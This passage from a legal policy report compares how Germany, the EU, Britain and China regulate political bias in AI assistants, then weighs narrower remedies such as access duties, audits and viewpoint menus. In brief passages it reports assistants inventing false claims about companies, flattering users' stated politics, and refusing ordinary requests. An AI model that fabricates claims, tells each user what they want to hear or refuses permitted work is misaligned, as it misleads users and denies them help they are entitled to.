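German law sets few rules for an AI assistant's answers. It requires journalistic websites to follow recognized professional standards, but Oster and Busch conclude that AI answers are not journalism because no human editor checks them. They give the example of an assistant that invents a false claim shortly before a federal election. The provider is responsible for the claim as its own content, but no general rule requires content to be true. The provider owes fewer duties of care than a search engine that only ranks links, and Oster and Busch think it should owe more.

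They want the states to create a separate legal category for AI search. Providers would have to name and link their sources, avoid discriminating against journalism when generating answers, and take all technically possible measures against invented claims and systematic distortion. The last requirement could become an answer duty if regulators counted a political lean as distortion. The states are also considering their own reforms. In an October 2025 outline, their broadcasting commission, the Rundfunkkommission (2025), names ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries among the services it wants to hold responsible for their role in forming opinions.

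### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The ZAK's view that an AI answer is the provider's own content had recent support from a court. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes how a Munich regional court held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction on 28 May 2026. The ruling became widely known in June. PPC Land lists the court's three reasons:

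- the summaries use wording of their own
- they made claims that appeared in none of the sources
- treating them like search results would leave the victims of false claims without a legal remedy

Google has announced an appeal, so the German ruling on its AI Overviews isn't final. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's reply that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

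A Munich court held Google liable for its summaries because Google had created the text. The court also denied the summaries free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them, according to the trade magazine Security Management. In Ohio, a similar finding, that Google creates its own results page, helped the company escape common-carrier duties.

Oster and Busch don't go that far. They argue that a provider's freedom of communication covers its AI answers, and that the protection should be stronger the more an answer reflects a human decision. But one legitimate reason they list for restricting that freedom is to protect public debate from one-sided power over opinion. The US Supreme Court rejected nearly the same reason in *Moody*. An American legislature could copy Germany's user threshold and complaint procedure, but it could not justify them as a way to achieve political balance,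 which is their purpose in Germany.

### The EU's rules on risks to elections

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, whether their services could harm elections, public debate or fundamental rights, among other things, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, and approved researchers can request data. Kuenzler and Schmid note that fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

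ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026. It is the first AI chatbot the European Commission has classified as a very large online search engine, and it has about 159 million users in the EU, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so nobody can yet judge how well the rules work for an assistant.

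If OpenAI found that ChatGPT sometimes gave the wrong date for an election, it would have to act, for example by linking to the official election website. If it found that ChatGPT's answers favoured one party, the Commission could ask whether this was a risk to public debate and what OpenAI had done to reduce it. OpenAI could choose the remedy, such as retraining the model, showing more sources or warning users. The Act doesn't set a standard of even-handedness, and a party that scored badly in a paired-prompt test would have no right to equal treatment. Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes the duties as risk reduction, audits and access to data.

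A less prominent provision of the Act comes closer to an access duty. It requires online intermediaries to enforce their terms of use objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' freedom of expression. A campaign group could cite this if OpenAI closed the group's account over its politics, although OpenAI might reply that the provision was written for companies that host users' posts.

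It is unclear how far the Act covers AI assistants, because it was written for services that pass on information from others. The EU adopted it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oster and Busch think ChatGPT's web search fits the Act's definition of a search engine, which allows results "in any format", but that answers in the provider's own words mostly fall outside the Act. They also give arguments for the Commission's broader reading, including that a narrower one would leave a gap in regulation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

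The EU's other major law on the subject, the AI Act, also does little to address political bias. Kuenzler and Schmid say its rules on bias in training data mainly concern health, safety, fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination. They conclude that legislators designed neither law with assistants' influence on voters in mind, and that both affect political bias mostly as a by-product of other aims.

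The United States could adopt the audits and data access more easily than the duty to reduce risks. An American agency that told OpenAI to reduce ChatGPT's harm to public debate would be asking the company to change ChatGPT's answers about politics. Even a duty to report on such harms could be struck down under *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the California social media case.

### Britain's due impartiality rules

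Under the Communications Act 2003, British television and radio news must be accurate and duly impartial. Other programmes must be duly impartial on political controversies and current public policy. The regulator, Ofcom, defines "due" in its Broadcasting Code as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme", so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. On the most important controversies, they must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight. An opinionated presenter is allowed if the programme, or a series of linked programmes, also reflects other views.

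When someone complains, Ofcom decides whether the programme may have broken the Code. If so, it asks the broadcaster to respond, reviews the recording and publishes a decision. It considers how the programme treated opposing views, what audiences expect from the channel, and the broadcaster's freedom of expression. It can fine the broadcaster or revoke its licence for serious breaches.

In 2019 Ofcom fined the Russian state-funded channel RT £200,000 for seven programmes about the war in Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. RT sued, and British courts upheld Ofcom's decisions. But Ofcom lost to GB News, a channel with many conservative presenters, in court. It had found that two programmes hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a member of Parliament, broke a rule that normally bars politicians from reading the news. In February 2025 the High Court overturned both findings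 because Ofcom had blurred its Code's distinction between news and current affairs. So an impartiality rule can work for decades and deal with flagrant cases, but the regulator may still misjudge closer ones, which makes it valuable for broadcasters to be able to appeal to an independent court.

Neither Ofcom nor the British government appears to have proposed applying due impartiality rules to AI assistants. These rules apply to licensed broadcasters and leave newspapers free to take sides, and an assistant does not need a broadcasting licence. Britain's main intervention in AI search has been commercial. Cousins (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that in June the competition regulator required Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI summaries.

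If Parliament extended the rules, it would face fewer constitutional obstacles than Congress would. British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down.

### China's control over answers

China regulates AI answers directly and doesn't aim for neutrality. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. They also require providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex and age, but the list doesn't include political opinion. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

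A 2024 technical standard, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025, sets out how to test a model. Providers prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, plus separate sets of questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer.

| Sample | Passing result |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 questions from the main set | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
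| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every question. Some of its questions cover China's political system and history, so the model has to discuss those subjects acceptably.

China has thus solved several practical problems with an answer duty. It sets passing scores, penalizes needless refusals, and avoids disputes over balance by letting the state decide which political answers are acceptable. Opponents of a neutrality duty can point out that an American regulator would need many of the same tools, including test questions and a passing score, and that a later government could change the questions. Supporters can answer that British and German regulators already judge political content and media access without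 dictating a single view, and that companies can challenge their decisions in court.

Refusals alone are poor evidence of state control. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more requests to criticize restrictive governments than either of the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the Board ran the tests from Australia, so they don't show how DeepSeek's app answers users in China.

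A rule like China's would be unconstitutional in the United States because it would punish companies for the political views they express. Companies can avoid the federal "woke AI" order by not selling to the government, but any company that offers an assistant to the Chinese public must follow China's rule.

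## Could narrower measures address the same concern?

Narrower measures could prevent much of the exclusion and secrecy that worry supporters of a neutrality duty, without requiring officials to grade political answers. But none of them would reliably correct a political lean that most assistants share.

### An access duty alone

An access duty alone would cover only accounts, speed and prices, so a regulator could enforce it without reading any answers. Providers could still turn some customers away. In a history of such refusals, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman finds that American law allowed "reasonable deplatforming", meaning that companies had no absolute duty to serve but could exclude customers only in limited cases they could justify. A provider could drop a customer for fraud, for example, but not because of the customer's opinions.

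Some conservatives want a similar rule for social media. *Preventing Big Tech Censorship*, from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, offers states a model bill that would treat the major platforms as common carriers. Platforms could not remove state residents or restrict content for its political views. They would also have to tell users about restrictions, explain them and hear appeals. Notice and appeal would work equally well for AI accounts. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed such rules for social networks after Twitter and Facebook removed Donald Trump. It prefers to stop dominant platforms from shutting out competitors and to make their moderation more transparent.

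An access duty would not help someone who asks about voter ID and gets a slanted answer. It might also apply to few cases. The Heartland Institute's complaint about Claude, for instance, concerned a refused request, not a closed account.

### Equal terms for deployers

A deployer can't always switch models as easily as a person can open another app. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) suggests that companies selling access to models could be required to accept all customers, with limited exceptions, and charge them similar prices. The paper's main concern is economic, because these companies may favour their own products over their customers'. It also argues that if many information services depend on a few models, the models' owners gain outsized influence over public debate, which they could use for profit or ideological ends.

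*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) turns this idea into a draft statute, with wording modelled on the 1934 law for telephone companies. The statute would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similar customers in price, speed, reliability, usage limits or access to particular versions of a model. It would also require providers to publish their prices and their policies on denying service.

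Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used a version of Claude by default. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, a deal that later fell through, Anthropic gave the start-up five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. An AI company could withdraw its model from a political party's chatbot with as little notice.

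Ramzanali and Rajan had commercial rivals in mind, but their draft also bans any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a class of persons. A court could read that to protect customers on either side of the voter ID debate. The exceptions would then cause most of the arguments. One concerns deceptive activity, and a provider might try to put a climate-sceptic think tank's website in that category. (As drafted, this exception says only that the law doesn't require providers to protect against deception. Presumably it should say that the law doesn't prevent them from doing so.)

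Non-discrimination rules would also be difficult to enforce. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that regulators find them harder to police than structural separation, which keeps a company out of a line of business. A 1906 law, for example, stopped railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. Under a non-discrimination rule, a regulator has to compare how a company treats different customers, and those customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. But separation wouldn't solve the political problem, because a separated company can still choose which customers to serve.

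Equal terms have support from people with no stake in the argument about political bias, including Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the FCC. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, compare today's model companies to the internet providers that once blocked or slowed competing services. Sceptics reply that a leading AI company can't exploit its position for long, because a competitor may soon release a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of temporary monopolies can still do lasting damage. Their answer is especially strong for political groups, because a party that loses its chatbot two weeks before an election isn't helped by a better offer after the vote.

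A law that covered only the dominant assistant could miss the most important supplier of models to businesses. ChatGPT has far more users than Anthropic's Claude, but Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model access in 2025. Their draft avoids this problem by covering companies of any size that offer such a model.

### Published rules and independent audits

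A law could require the largest providers to publish the rules and system prompts that govern their assistants' political answers, and to let independent auditors test the models. The law would set no passing score for these tests. A provider would break the law only by hiding or misstating its rules or by obstructing the auditors.

Carriers used to have a similar obligation. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that carriers had to file and publish their prices and could not charge anything different. A group that an assistant refused could likewise check the refusal against the published rule.

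Audits could also find a political lean that nobody intended, which published rules would not reveal. Auditors would have to publish their prompts and the model's replies as well as the totals, because a different mix of prompts can reverse the result. Several auditors with different politics would be more credible than a single official one.

Reason objects that the political-bias audits in Senator Blackburn's draft bill could in practice require a pro-conservative slant while Republicans are in power. An audit with no passing score gives officials less leverage, though they could still respond to a bad score with a threatening letter like the ones from Missouri's attorney general.

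However, a provider could publish a poor score and change nothing. A vague disclosure could even protect it from a claim of deception. In a comment on the FTC's proposal quoted by CyberScoop, Purnell and Thierer doubt that the agency could prove deception when most language models already have disclosure statements. A notice that an assistant can make mistakes reveals nothing about its politics, so a statute would have to require providers to disclose the rules themselves.

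Disclosure has some support in Congress. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

### A choice of viewpoints

Another option is to let users choose the assistant's political perspective. An assistant could offer conservative, progressive and balanced settings, or let people add a viewpoint written by an organisation they trust. OpenAI already allows some of this, since users can ask its assistant to depart from its objective default.

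A menu would make finding the exact political centre less important, but the provider would still have to choose a default for people who never open the settings. For controversial questions, Stray recommends defaulting to the answer that both sides approve of equally when nothing more specific is known. A menu could use that answer as its default and still let people choose another.

Somebody would also have to write the viewpoints, and a mostly progressive staff might produce a conservative setting that few conservatives recognized as their own, or the reverse. One check is the "ideological Turing test", which Stray mentions as a modern standard for fair debate. A person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent's allies can't tell it from the real thing. Each side could apply this test to the setting meant to represent it.

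A company that voluntarily offers a menu of political viewpoints faces few legal problems. A law requiring the menu would be legally risky in the United States because it would make the company produce political arguments it might not want to make. Letting outside groups supply the viewpoints would help only a little, since the company's model would still write the sentences.

### "Assistant neutrality"

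Srinivasan uses the term "assistant neutrality" for four obligations that leave the content of answers alone:

- No contract could tie a phone's assistant button or wake word to one company, and users could easily assign it to another.
- Assistants would disclose their sources.
- Rival assistants could buy access to web indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
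- The public could see a short set of figures on compliance, such as the share of answers that name their sources.

Phone makers could still choose a default, and assistants wouldn't have to rearrange search results or reveal their models' internal parameters. A regulator could check most of the obligations by reading contracts and counting links, which is much easier than judging whether an answer is fair.

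It is easy to count how often an assistant names its sources, but the count doesn't measure which sources it chooses. An assistant that cited only conservative newspapers on voter ID would score 100%. The plan therefore doesn't impose a source duty, though the links would give people some of the evidence they would need to enforce one.

Srinivasan thinks the FTC could act under its existing powers, but in 2013 the agency closed an investigation into alleged bias in Google's search results without finding a violation, and it declined to impose a general duty of neutrality. She relies on a 2022 policy statement that took a broader view of which methods of competition the FTC can prohibit as unfair. A later commission could withdraw that statement, so a statute would be a safer basis.

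### Remedies against Google

Courts and regulators have already imposed some competition measures. The 2025 ruling in the US search case restricted Google's exclusive default contracts and required it to share some data with rivals and supply them with some search results. Srinivasan notes that the court didn't address how assistants put their answers together or how visible they make other people's work.

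In July 2026 the EU went further under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must let Android users call up their preferred assistant by voice, as they can now do with Gemini by saying "Hey Google". It must also let rival assistants act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. From January 2027 it must share anonymized search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web.

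The changes to Android will take longer. Users should begin to benefit in July 2027, but Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that Google has until August 2028 to open up wake words. It also criticizes the Commission for letting Google restrict five of the most valuable features to assistants that pass a certification process, which Google or a body it approves will run. Applicants may have to show that their assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is difficult to measure. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, but a small conservative or socialist assistant could still depend on a competitor's judgement of whether it is safe.

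Google, by contrast, warns that giving outside apps deep access to phones risks a security catastrophe, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do more damage than one that only answers questions, so some screening seems justified, even if Google is a poor choice to run it.

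The EU's order could also strengthen ChatGPT, the largest assistant. OpenAI has no phone operating system, so ChatGPT may gain more from an open Android than a newcomer would. The same law doesn't put similar duties on ChatGPT because, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

### Does competition bring political variety?

So far, competition has brought little variety in assistants' political leanings. Stray cites a 2024 study in which models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and xAI generally scored as left-libertarian. In the 2025 survey, American readers saw a left-leaning slant even in models from xAI, which set out to be different.

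Shared training text may explain some of the similarity between assistants, and a new company that trains on the same web pages could develop the same political lean. Rivals that improve their search with Google's data might also choose similar sources. Counting assistants exaggerates the variety, because many run on a few companies' models.

Companies differ much more in what they refuse. In the Oversight Board's tests, assistants refused anywhere from none to more than half of the requests to criticize restrictive governments. When one assistant refuses a request, people can often get help from another. Competition is therefore a reasonable substitute for a rule against refusals if people know about the alternatives, but it is a poor substitute for an answer duty.

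Competition might still reduce assistants' political lean, even without creating variety. If customers want fair answers, as readers in the 2025 survey seemed to, companies have a reason to compete on fairness. Several assistants could then become similar because they are all reasonably neutral.

### Would assistants flatter each side?

Customers might instead prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Assistants can already do this without a partisan competitor, as researchers found when they told six models that the user was a conservative Republican.

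AI companies seem to have a real but modest commercial incentive to flatter users' political views. In the survey by Stray and his colleagues, people approved slightly more of answers that argued only for their own side than of the best balanced answers. A company that wants customers from both parties might accept that small loss of approval, but a small company that wants only conservatives or only progressives has less reason to. Neither this survey nor the tests of the six models measured how people choose among rival assistants over months, so nobody knows how strong the incentive is in practice.

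Most of the narrower measures would not address flattery. A provider could serve everyone on equal terms, publish its rules and link to its sources, and still tell each user what they want to hear. Auditors who used only new accounts could also miss it. They would need to ask the same questions from accounts with conservative and progressive histories and compare the answers.

### The measures compared

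| Measure | Who is bound | Duty it serves | Ease of enforcement | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access duty alone | The largest providers | Access | Fairly easy for accounts and prices, harder for single requests | Fairly low for accounts, higher for single requests |
| Equal terms for deployers | Companies that sell access to models | Access | Hard, because customers may fear their supplier and poor service can have innocent causes | Fairly low |
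| Published rules and audits with no required score | The largest providers | Disclosure, with evidence about answers | Easy to check publication, harder to agree on tests | Low for the rules themselves, higher if the law imposes political labels |
| Choice of viewpoints | Providers | None directly, though users gain control over answers | Easy to see whether the choice exists, hard to judge its quality | Low if voluntary, high if compulsory |
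| Assistant neutrality | Phone, browser and assistant companies, and owners of key data | Disclosure, with some help for sources | Fairly easy, because most of it involves contracts and links | Low for contracts, uncertain if the FTC acts without a new law |
| Limits on default contracts and sharing of search data | Google | None directly | Moderate, with continuing supervision | Low on free-speech grounds, and a court has already ordered a version |
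| Opening Android to rival assistants | Google, in the EU | None directly | Hard, because Google helps decide who qualifies | Low on free-speech grounds, but it would need a new law or court order |
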